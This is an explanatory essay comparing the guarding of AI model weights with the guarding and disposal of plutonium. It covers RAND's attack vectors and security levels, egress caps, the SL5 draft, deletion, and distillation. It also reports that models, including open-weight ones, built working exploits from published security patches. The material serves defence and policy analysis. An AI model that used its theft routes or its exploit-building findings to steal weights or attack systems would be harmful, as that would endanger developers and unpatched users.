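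Lags are longer in some fields. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. The seven-month figure comes from AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI has fewer networks than tasks and regards them as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

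Epoch AI has since published a similar figure. A data analysis from 16 October 2026, listed in its *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on an index of cyber ability. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

The true gap may be larger. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were among the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its July estimate whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest American closed-weight models. Kimi K3 did better, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a wide gap remains in offensive cyber tasks.

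*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's general figure from four months to nearly eight. The post calls the data imperfect and adds that the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some of the outside companies that run open-weight models for testers may run them badly. The criticism also applies less to AISI's simulated networks, which are not public benchmarks.

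All these estimates put the lag at less than a year, so a thief would have a head start of months over anyone willing to wait for a free equivalent. The head start would last longer if developers stopped publishing strong models.

The danger continues after the head start ends, because many more people then have a model of the same ability, without the guardrails and monitoring that a closed-weight developer can apply. AISI therefore calls the head start a preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed-weight models.

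### Whether old weights become safer

Whether an old model can still do harm depends partly on how much its targets have changed. The clearest reason for the danger to fall is that companies repair their software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how much better AI models became at finding security flaws in the Firefox browser over a few months. Once a flaw is gone from every computer, no model can exploit it. A defender with a newer model can also look for flaws that an attacker with an older one would miss.

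But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, mainly to protect users who are slow to update. Attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, which used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each of these attacks turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build such attacks with their guardrails off, but fewer than Mythos Preview.

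Open-weight models can now do some of this work. According to a report of 29 October 2026 listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed a single click from the victim.

Such results weaken the hope that patches will make old weights harmless. An attacker can use a model trained before a flaw was discovered, because the patch supplies the information the model lacks. Attackers could keep using an old model against new software for as long as the software contained flaws the model could exploit and some users were slow to update. Defenders can shorten the delay by delivering updates faster, which in the Firefox case would probably help more than any control on GLM-5.3, since anyone can already download its weights.

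Running an old model also becomes easier, because it needs the same amount of memory while memory and computing get cheaper. If rental prices fell by 30 per cent a year, the eight accelerators needed for a model the size of Mistral Large 4, at about $17,500 a month in 2025, would cost about $2,900 a month five years later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. This shows that an old model's abilities will become available on home computers through newer, smaller models, but not that the old weights will run there.

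Better tools can also get more out of the same weights. Mozilla attributes its progress both to more capable models and to better techniques for directing them, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms. Someone holding an old model can adopt such techniques when they become public, or train the model further. The same file may therefore be able to do more two years after release than its developer measured on release day. Similarly, advanced weapons programmes learned to make a bomb with less than half of the 8 kg of plutonium associated with a first-generation design.

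For cyberattacks, old weights will probably become less dangerous to organisations that update quickly and more dangerous to those that do not, because the attacker's costs fall while neglected systems stay the same. If a model ever became good enough to guide a novice through the laboratory work for a biological weapon, its weights would probably stay dangerous for longer, because people's vulnerability to disease cannot be fixed with a software update and new vaccines take much longer to develop than new software. Controls on laboratories and on companies that make DNA to order could still improve.

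A developer can still plan to end strict protection of a model once anyone can download an equally capable one, because stealing the old model would then give a thief almost nothing new. The developer should be cautious about judging two models equal, given how much the estimated lag varies between tests. A plutonium store, by contrast, needs guards until the plutonium is removed.

### Three ways to dispose of plutonium

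Governments have considered three main ways of getting rid of separated plutonium, and only the first destroys a large part of it. In that method, a factory mixes plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, and a reactor then splits some of the plutonium atoms. The reactor also turns some of the uranium into new plutonium, so one pass through an ordinary power reactor reduces the total by very roughly a third. The rest ends up in spent fuel, mixed with fission products whose radiation again protects it from theft.

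Dilution is simpler. Workers blend the oxide powder with a material that makes the plutonium hard to extract, pack the mixture into drums and send it to a deep repository. The United States has used the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which lies in a bed of salt about 650 metres below the surface in New Mexico. Immobilisation, the third method, fixes the plutonium in a solid such as a ceramic, which is also meant to be buried eventually.

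Dilution and immobilisation destroy almost none of the plutonium, but they make it slow, expensive and conspicuous to recover. This is a strong barrier against thieves but a weaker one against the state that owns the repository, which could reopen it. Dilution also leaves the mixture of isotopes unchanged, so weapon-grade plutonium would still be weapon-grade if someone dug it up and purified it.

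### How the United States and Russia abandoned their agreement

In 2000 the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. As amended in 2010, it committed each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium it no longer needed for defence, or 4,250 significant quantities, by using it as reactor fuel. The American fuel plant in South Carolina ran years late and far over budget, and the US government decided to dilute and bury its share instead.

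Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, largely because the United States had changed the method on its own, according to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). The United States gave up the fuel plant two years later. Russia withdrew from the agreement in October 2025. Its lower house adopted the withdrawal law on 8 October and its upper house approved it on 22 October, according to IPFM's translation, *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). President Putin signed it later that month.

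The agreement had never legally been in force. Dmitry Medvedev, then president, signed a ratification law in 2011, but it could take effect only after official publication, and the government never published it. A 2016 decree forbidding any military use of the plutonium apparently still applies, since the new law does not revoke it. IPFM calls the decree's legal status unclear, and another decree could cancel it. Russia has little reason to cancel it while it has some 88 tonnes of other plutonium available for weapons.

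Surplus plutonium can return to military use if nobody disposes of it. IPFM reports that the French government has said it will make new weapons as necessary with plutonium from those it dismantled in the 1990s.

### From burial to reactor fuel in the United States

The United States has also stopped most of its burial programme. On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the Secretary of Energy to halt dilution and disposal except where the government has legal obligations to South Carolina. The secretary must instead process the surplus plutonium and offer it to companies as material for advanced reactor fuel. The executive order appears in the Federal Register as *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025).

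By the end of 2024 the United States had disposed of 5.3 tonnes of plutonium as waste, up from 4.7 tonnes two years earlier, according to IPFM. At that rate, disposing of 34 tonnes would have taken more than a century. The world's declared civil stock grew by about 5 tonnes in 2024 alone, nearly as much as the United States had disposed of in total.

The Department of Energy (2026) says that nearly 20 tonnes of plutonium are now on offer. It chose Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear for negotiations, which began on 27 May 2026. The companies would pay to build, run and decommission the plants that process the plutonium. They must also submit plans for its security, transport and final disposition.

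Supporters see plutonium as a solution to a fuel shortage. Jacob DeWitte, who runs Oklo, told reporters that it could serve as a "bridge fuel" while American companies build more capacity to enrich uranium. Nilsen (2026), in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*, quotes three Democratic opponents in Congress who argue that the United States cannot discourage other countries from using plutonium in civil reactors if it does so itself. In The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. seeks to give weapons-grade plutonium to startups for fuel*, Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, says that countries that tried this before concluded that the material was a liability.

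The plan also faces a possible legal challenge. In September 2026, environmental and watchdog groups demanded that the government hold a public environmental review before it transfers 19.7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium (nuclear-news, *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026).

If the companies succeed, their reactors will destroy plutonium that burial would have left intact. But the material must first leave guarded federal stores and pass through new private factories as powder or liquid, when it is hardest to account for. Burial would have avoided most of this handling. The IAEA expects fuel plants to account for plutonium with an uncertainty of 0.5 per cent, which is almost 100 kg for 19.7 tonnes. The fuel plan could therefore reduce the danger in the long run but increase it for a decade or more.

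### The United Kingdom's decision to immobilise

The United Kingdom has chosen the opposite course for its civil plutonium. In 2011 its government leaned towards turning the plutonium into MOX, but on 24 January 2025 it announced that it would immobilise the material and eventually bury it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero said that indefinite storage would leave future generations with security and proliferation risks, and that immobilisation would put the material "beyond reach" soonest and with the greatest confidence of success. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Plutonium* (2025) adds that no British reactor project uses plutonium fuel and that the country's MOX plant closed in 2011.

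In December 2025, workers at Sellafield turned a first can of plutonium residue into a stable form of waste. According to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *UK achieves first plutonium milestone*, about 400 cans of this residue, a by-product of old manufacturing processes, are to go through the same existing plant. Most of the stock is oxide powder, and engineers still have to design and prove the technology to treat it. The government has allocated £154 million over five years to help.

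Construction of the main plants should begin around the end of the decade, the whole programme will take many decades, and the repository does not exist yet. In the meantime, the United Kingdom has to guard nearly all of its 116.8 tonnes of plutonium as before. Even a government that has decided to dispose of its plutonium, and has the money and expertise to do so, has to guard it for at least another generation.

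### Watching plutonium go

Inspectors can follow plutonium through disposal. They can measure the contents of each can, seal it, watch workers blend or immobilise the plutonium, and track numbered containers into a repository. If the plutonium goes into a reactor, they can check the fuel before loading and later confirm from its radiation that it has been irradiated. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states without nuclear weapons, safeguards on material can end once the agency determines that it has been consumed, is too diluted to use or is practicably irrecoverable.

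The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom are nuclear-weapon states, so they would have to agree to such inspections separately. Secrecy is another obstacle, because much of the American surplus is still in weapon components whose design inspectors are not allowed to see. The government can first melt or convert these into an unclassified form, but inspectors then have to trust that it has not kept some plutonium back. The inspectors' measurements would also have the usual errors.

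Even so, the inspectors would have confirmed a lasting reduction. A state that has irradiated or buried 34 tonnes of plutonium has 34 tonnes less to use, whatever else it may be hiding, and would need years to replace them.

### Deleting a model

Deleting a known copy of a model is easy by comparison, but an ordinary delete command isn't enough, because it usually removes only the record of where the file is. The contents stay on the drive until other data replaces them. Overwriting a file the size of Mistral Large 4 takes about 18 minutes, roughly as long as hashing it. Shredding the drive also works.

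Encryption makes deletion faster still. A developer that has stored the weights only in encrypted form can make every encrypted copy useless at once by destroying the key, which is typically 256 bits long. This works even for lost backups and stolen encrypted copies. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Anyone who saved the decrypted weights then, or copied the key before the developer destroyed it, would still have a working model.

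An inspector can also check that a particular drive no longer holds the model by filling the drive to capacity with random data and later reading all of the data back. If the inspector reads back all 2 terabytes from a 2-terabyte drive, the drive had no room for a 1-terabyte model. The inspector has to know the drive's true capacity, and the test can't rule out copies on other drives.

Finding all the copies is the difficult part, even for an honest developer. During training, programs save the weights at regular intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work, and the last few of these may be almost as capable as the finished model. There may also be compressed versions, versions trained further for particular customers, backups in other cities and copies in the memory of running servers. If the developer has published the weights, searching for every copy is futile. AISI describes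 the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible, because people can keep and pass on copies that nobody monitors.

One complete copy of a model's weights is as useful as many, so deleting weights removes the capability only if no other copy survives, and nobody can prove that. Deletion is easy, but people who witness it learn very little about what remains. Witnesses to the destruction of plutonium can rely on the result, although plutonium is hard to destroy.

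In an agreement between states, a promise to delete a dangerous model is therefore worth much less than a promise to dispose of plutonium. Deletion would be most convincing if the model had never left a few isolated machines and complete logs had been kept since the start of training. The developer has to meet these conditions before anyone asks for the deletion.

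## Guarding the stock against theft

Most of the world's separated plutonium will stay in storage for decades, and its owners have to guard it. They do this by making a theft take longer than the guards need to respond. Sensors raise an alarm, walls and locks slow the intruder down, and armed guards arrive before the plutonium has gone. For this to work:

time to get through the barriers after the alarm > time for the guards to arrive

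Barriers give the guards more time only if the intruder still has to get through them after the alarm. Suppose the guards need 10 minutes to arrive. If a sensor on the outer fence raises the alarm and the intruder needs another 20 minutes to reach the plutonium and leave with it, the guards will arrive in time. If the first sensor is on the vault door and the rest of the theft takes 5 minutes, they will be too late, however thick the outer walls are.

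### Category I plutonium

The amount of protection depends on the kind and quantity of material. In the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), better known by its document number, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, the agency advises states to sort nuclear material into three categories. The limits for unirradiated plutonium are:

| Category | Amount of plutonium |
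|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more |
| II | Less than 2 kg but more than 500 g |
| III | 500 g or less but more than 15 g |

*Appendix M to Part 110*, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's export rules, applies the same limits to uranium-233. It counts material that has been in a reactor as "unirradiated" if it gives off no more than 1 gray an hour at one metre. At that rate, a person standing a metre away would need several hours to receive a dose likely to kill. Once the radiation from old spent fuel has fallen to this level, it no longer justifies weaker protection.

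Category I begins at 2 kg of plutonium, a quarter of the 8 kg significant quantity. A thief who avoided the best-guarded stores and took slightly less than 2 kg at a time would need five successful thefts to collect 8 kg.

The IAEA recommends keeping Category I material in an inner area within a larger protected area, and locking it in a strong room or vault when nobody is using it. Few people should have access, and guards should search them and their vehicles. Anyone working in the inner area should be under constant observation, for example through a two-person rule that forbids anyone from being alone with the material. A dishonest employee would then have to recruit or deceive a colleague. The agency also recommends regularly testing the whole system, including through exercises in which a mock attack force tries to defeat the guards.

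Workers leaving the inner area walk through a portal monitor, a frame of radiation detectors that looks like the metal detectors at an airport. Plutonium is a good target for such detectors because it gives off neutrons as well as gamma rays. A gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,000 neutrons a second. If plutonium-240 makes up 24 per cent of the material, as is typical for fuel from a pressurised-water reactor, 8 kg of plutonium emits about:

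8,000 g × 0.24 × 1,000 ≈ 1.9 million neutrons a second

A good portal monitor can detect a gram or so of unshielded plutonium on a person walking through, far less than the amounts an annual material balance could miss. Lead shielding stops most of the gamma rays but few of the neutrons, and a metal detector at the same exit would find the lead.

States are responsible for guarding their own plutonium against theft. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), the IAEA has no legal authority over this protection, though it helps states that ask. The agency's inspectors count plutonium in case the state itself diverts it.

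INFCIRC/225 is only guidance, but *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper written before the 2011 revision, notes that some bilateral agreements make it binding for the material supplied under them. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is binding on its members. It originally set protection requirements only for international transport, but an amendment that took effect in 2016 extended them to material in domestic use and storage. Each state still decides which attackers its guards must be able to defeat, and no foreign inspectors check its security measures.

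### The Munich seizure of 1994

On 10 August 1994, German police arrested a man at Munich airport who had flown in from Moscow with about 363 g of plutonium in his luggage. The plutonium was an oxide powder mixed with uranium. The supposed buyers were German undercover agents, and a parliamentary committee later investigated whether Germany's foreign intelligence service had itself created the demand for the plutonium. Russian officials denied that any of their plutonium was missing.

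The smuggler would have needed 22 such deliveries to supply 8 kg. The delivery was small enough to fall into Category III, and an accountant at a large reprocessing plant could not have noticed its loss, since it is less than half a per cent of the 80 kg standard error in an annual balance. A portal monitor would have been much more likely to detect it. Many Russian nuclear sites had no portal monitors in the early 1990s, because the Soviet Union had relied on closed towns, armed guards and the loyalty of its workers. The United States later helped pay for better fences, locks and detectors.

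The seizure is good evidence that someone had taken plutonium from a guarded site and was willing to sell it. It is weaker evidence of a market, because the only known customer was the police. It also doesn't show how many smugglers the police missed. But each delivery had to cross a border as a physical object that emitted radiation, so the authorities had several chances to find it.

### Weights that have to be in use

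Plutonium can be kept unused in a vault, but a developer that did the same with its model weights would earn nothing from them. In its study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) assumes that most uses of a frontier model require it to be online almost all the time, and calls this a difficult constraint on isolating the model.

RAND lists five settings in which developers have to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the developer's own use of a model, service to customers over the internet, and installation on another organisation's computers. The last gives a second organisation a copy to protect. When a developer serves customers online, many machines hold the weights in memory, and the network has to carry a constant stream of questions in and answers out. The equivalent for plutonium would be a vault that had to stay open all day while millions of strangers passed notes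 through the door.

Unlike plutonium, a stolen weight file gives off no radiation. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer may have no reason to look for a stolen copy.

One reason weights are easier to guard is that hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Customers need only the model's answers, and most researchers can work through an interface that runs the model for them. RAND considers weights easier to protect than the model's architecture (the layout of the formula), which many more employees need to know and an engineer can memorize.

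### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and searched the literature for methods that could help a thief reach weights. They call such a method an attack vector. They included it if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to secret cases. The result was 38 vectors in nine categories:

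| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 |
| Misusing passwords and other credentials | 4 |
| Undermining the system that controls access | 4 |
| Getting round the main security system | 3 |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping | 3 |
| Physical access, up to an armed break-in or military takeover | 7 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 |
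| Bribing, coercing or planting people | 5 |

Of the 38 attack vectors, 12 rely on physical access or on people and would be familiar to the guards of a plutonium store. Most of the other 26 depend on computers and networks, so the attacker may be in another country. RAND concludes that defences have to be varied, because strong protection against one category of attack does not stop the others. One of the AI-specific methods, distillation, does not involve taking the weights file.

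The experts also rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The assumed victim was an average technology company with only widely available security products. Eight vectors got the lowest score for the three weaker classes but a higher score for at least one of the two strongest. A company that prepares only for criminals would therefore leave some vectors open to a capable state.

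These scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion. The experts agreed that insiders were a significant danger and largely agreed about ordinary computer intrusion and weaker attackers, but they differed widely about the methods and abilities of leading states. RAND warns that its ratings may be too low, because many of the security officials it interviewed said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

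### Five levels of protection

From these ratings RAND derived five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders |
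| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

SL1 consists mainly of good office practice, such as logging access and requiring more than a password to log in. At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them in transit, and monitors the copies on its network. RAND notes that SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

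SL3 is the first level at which the precautions resemble those of a plutonium store. The developer moves the weights to dedicated machines and limits who can reach them. Sensitive actions need approval from several people, like the two-person rule in a vault, and authorised staff use the model only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage, a ban on electronic devices nearby, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 is meant to stop attacks that are more skilled and a higher priority for the attacker. RAND estimates that the attackers SL4 is meant to stop can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but that even the leading states rarely mount an SL5-level operation.

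RAND's security levels serve much the same purpose as the design basis threat in nuclear security, which describes the attackers that a site's guards must be able to defeat. The owner of 3 kg of plutonium can look up the material's category, but a developer must first judge how dangerous its model is. RAND leaves that judgement to others and says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A nuclear regulator can withdraw an operator's licence for failing to protect plutonium, whereas RAND's levels are binding only if a company adopts them or a government requires them.

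### Capping how much data can leave

A weights file is much larger than the answers a model gives to any one customer, so a developer can make theft harder by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. This is called an egress limit. It works even if the thief has disguised the file, because it applies to the amount of data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt for such limits.

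Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary egress limits with its Claude Opus 4 model, but it did not say what the limits were. They were among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise any access to the weights and another that allows only approved programs to run on employees' computers. Anthropic's security systems can also block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying a model. The company expected eventually to set the egress limits so low that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before anyone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network.

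The cap provides the same kind of delay as the walls of a plutonium store. Suppose a developer caps outgoing data at 1 megabit a second, which is slower than almost any home internet connection. At that rate, the 8.4 × 10¹² bits of the 8-bit Mistral Large 4 would take:

8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days

Smaller editions of the model would take less time:

| Edition of Mistral Large 4 | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
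|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.05 terabytes | 2.3 hours | 97 days |
| 4-bit | 610 gigabytes | 1.4 hours | 56 days |
| Smallest Unsloth edition | 233 gigabytes | 31 minutes | 22 days |

A developer should base its limit on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing. If its staff need ten days to notice and stop a slow leak, even the 22 days it would take to leak the smallest version give them enough time. With no limit, they would have to react within half an hour.

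These times assume that the thief can use all the permitted traffic, but the developer needs that traffic to serve customers. At about 4 bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, or 2.7 billion a day. That is enough for about 5 million answers of 500 tokens each, but not for a large public service. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 terabytes of text, nearly four times the size of the 8-bit file. Its cap would have to be at least 370 megabits a second, and at that rate the whole file could get out in a little over six hours.

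A theft on that scale would double the traffic or crowd out customers, so somebody would probably notice. If the thief could use only 1 per cent of the flow unnoticed, the theft would take 26 days. In a busy service, protection therefore depends much more on how well the developer monitors its traffic than on the cap.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for RAND's highest security level. It would have hardware enforce a cap on outgoing data, so that the cap limits a theft even if nobody detects the attempt. This approach assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where they are not, the developer needs other controls. The draft also suggests ways to reduce the outward flow, such as keeping data-heavy programs inside the boundary and removing a model's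 intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

### What SL5 would require

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes an attacker far beyond anything a company normally prepares for. The operation is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

The proposed network has no outside connections and keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved software and have a hardware cap on outgoing data. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and staff use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the cap. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against radio emissions and double-doored entrances that admit one person at a time. Only people with the highest of five internal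 clearances may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

This comes close to a plutonium vault, but the developer could no longer serve the public from the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they have in mind a company whose models are about to automate AI research. They expect such a company to gain more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. Its outputs would also be smaller than those of a public service, so a low cap would restrict it less. SL5 in this form is not practical for a company that depends on selling answers to millions of people.

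The draft requires security features that today's accelerators lack and that chipmakers need years to add. The cap could also make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, because the machines would have to exchange too much data. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a hostile state's agents, or whether the government would have to help. A state that stores plutonium does not have this problem, because it can run background checks on the guards itself.

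The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wrote the draft. It wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Security executives at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though according to the acknowledgments, contributors do not necessarily endorse the text. The task force started with the requirements that take longest to meet, such as those for buildings and chips, because a company that starts on them only once it has a dangerous model will be years late.

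### How well developers protect their weights

Outsiders have little information for judging a company's security, because publishing a full description would help thieves. Anthropic said in 2025 that its measures were aimed at sophisticated attackers without state backing. That is close to SL3, although the company said it still needed to improve against some threats, including sophisticated insiders.

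Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk given that May, guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies, and it is now more than a year old. She also said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

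Her task force's page at the Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, describes current best practice as short of SL5, the highest level. It predicts that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. The task force exists to promote SL5, so it has a reason to emphasise the gap. But no company has publicly claimed that it could stop a leading state's top-priority operation, and RAND's list of past victims includes American intelligence agencies.

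The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centres for frontier training are a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in them, and that their operators must expect attacks from both states and skilled insiders. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since drafted guidance on AI data centre security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026, and the guidance may later influence what the government requires when it buys AI services.

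Five days after that deadline, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. He argued that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. Few thefts of weights are publicly known, according to Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French edition of a Reuters report on the letters. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

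RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within about a week. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Because both companies had shared copies with outsiders, the cases are weaker evidence about the security of servers that a developer controls, but they support RAND's advice to keep few copies in few places.

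The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because a careful thief would keep the copy secret and a company that discovered the theft would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. Khanna's request is therefore useful even if the replies stay confidential, since failed attempts would show who is trying to steal weights and how.

### Whether weights are worth guarding

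Alec Muffett, a computer security veteran, thinks the effort to secure model weights is misguided. His essay *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* responds to RAND with the history of Unix, an operating system owned by the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal conditions, which people widely ignored as they passed copies around. By about 1995 Linux, a free system with openly published code, had become a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out or survived in niches.

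Muffett thinks RAND's recommendations are good practice for protecting something like a company's personnel database but useless for frontier weights, because models spread and improve too quickly. He points out that less than two years after the first leak of a major company's model, hobbyists were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers. He thinks developers would do better to publish their work and stay ahead by innovating, and that countries that rely on secrecy will lose to those that don't.

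Muffett's history fits some weights better than others. AT&T lost control of code it had given to hundreds of universities, much as Meta lost control of a model it had given to researchers. A developer that sells only its model's answers has not handed out anything comparable. Linux was a new system that programmers wrote themselves, so its success shows that a secret can lose its value when someone builds an equivalent, but it is little evidence of whether the owner could have kept the secret. Most importantly, Muffett is concerned with who wins a commercial competition, whereas some models, unlike a leaked copy of Unix, can break into a company's network on their own.

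Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, defends the opposite position in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, but he concedes much of the case against it. He grants that attackers need to succeed only once and that strict security slows research. He also grants that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so none can accept a measure that, for example, halves the speed of its work. He expects most algorithmic secrets to leak, because an employee can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two.

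He argues that weights are different because the file is large, engineers can build cables and computers that limit how fast data moves, and almost nobody needs to handle the file directly. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which companies protect successfully even though billions of people rely on them. He also cites nuclear weapons, which armed forces keep secure and ready for use. He would apply the strictest protection only to a few models, and wants governments to help pay for research so that companies do not each have to solve the same problems.

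The comparison with private keys is only partly convincing. A key is tiny and can stay inside a small tamper-resistant device, while a large model has to run on racks of accelerators that were not designed to hide data from their owners. Brundage admits that the technology to keep weights encrypted in use was not yet ready for models of that size. His argument from file size is stronger, but it depends on the condition in the SL5 draft, because a few terabytes of weights no longer stand out if a company's models send out several terabytes of answers a day.

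Muffett is right that no developer can count on keeping a capability to itself for long, but this also means that guards only have to protect it for a limited time. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. A thief who began copying the 8-bit file on the day of a model's release, at a capped rate of 1 megabit a second, would finish after 97 days, less than four weeks before open-weight models matched the capability. AISI's longest estimate of the lag for cyber tasks is seven months, which would leave the thief almost four months ahead. Halving the cap would reduce that lead to less than three weeks.

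## Obtaining an equivalent without taking the weights

Someone who fails to steal a model's weights may still get something close to the model, whereas someone who fails to steal plutonium has to make it from scratch. A rival developer can train its own model on the guarded model's answers, or train one independently, which becomes cheaper as methods improve.

### Why buying electricity yields no plutonium

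A state without plutonium needs a reactor to make it and a reprocessing plant to extract it. As a rule of thumb, a reactor running on natural uranium makes a little under 1 gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. A small reactor that produces 25 megawatts of heat for 300 days a year would therefore make:

25 × 300 = 7,500 megawatt-days, or about 7 kg of plutonium

That is slightly less than one significant quantity. North Korea started a reactor of roughly this size in 1986 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, although it shut the reactor down for eight of those years under an agreement with the United States.

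Buying a reactor's electricity doesn't help a country obtain plutonium. A large power reactor makes some 8 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity and over 200 kg of plutonium in a year, but the plutonium stays in the spent fuel, so a neighbouring country could buy all of the electricity for decades without receiving any plutonium. A developer that sells a model's answers also keeps the weights on its own premises, but the answers carry information about how the model behaves, and another developer can train a model on them.

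### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary training compares the student's probabilities with the single token that came next in a text. A developer that owns both models can use the teacher's whole list of probabilities instead. If *q* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *p* for the student's, the loss for one token is:

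*L* = −(*q*₁ ln *p*₁ + *q*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.89. It falls to its minimum of about 0.80 only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the student also learns the teacher's probabilities for the second and third choices.

Customers of a closed-weight model usually see only the finished text. They can still train a student model on it with the same loss used for human-written text. This gives the student less information per token than the closed model's output probabilities would, but the text may contain worked solutions to hard problems. A model learning to solve such problems by reinforcement learning may fail many times before it succeeds, and a student that starts from the closed model's solutions can skip most of those failures.

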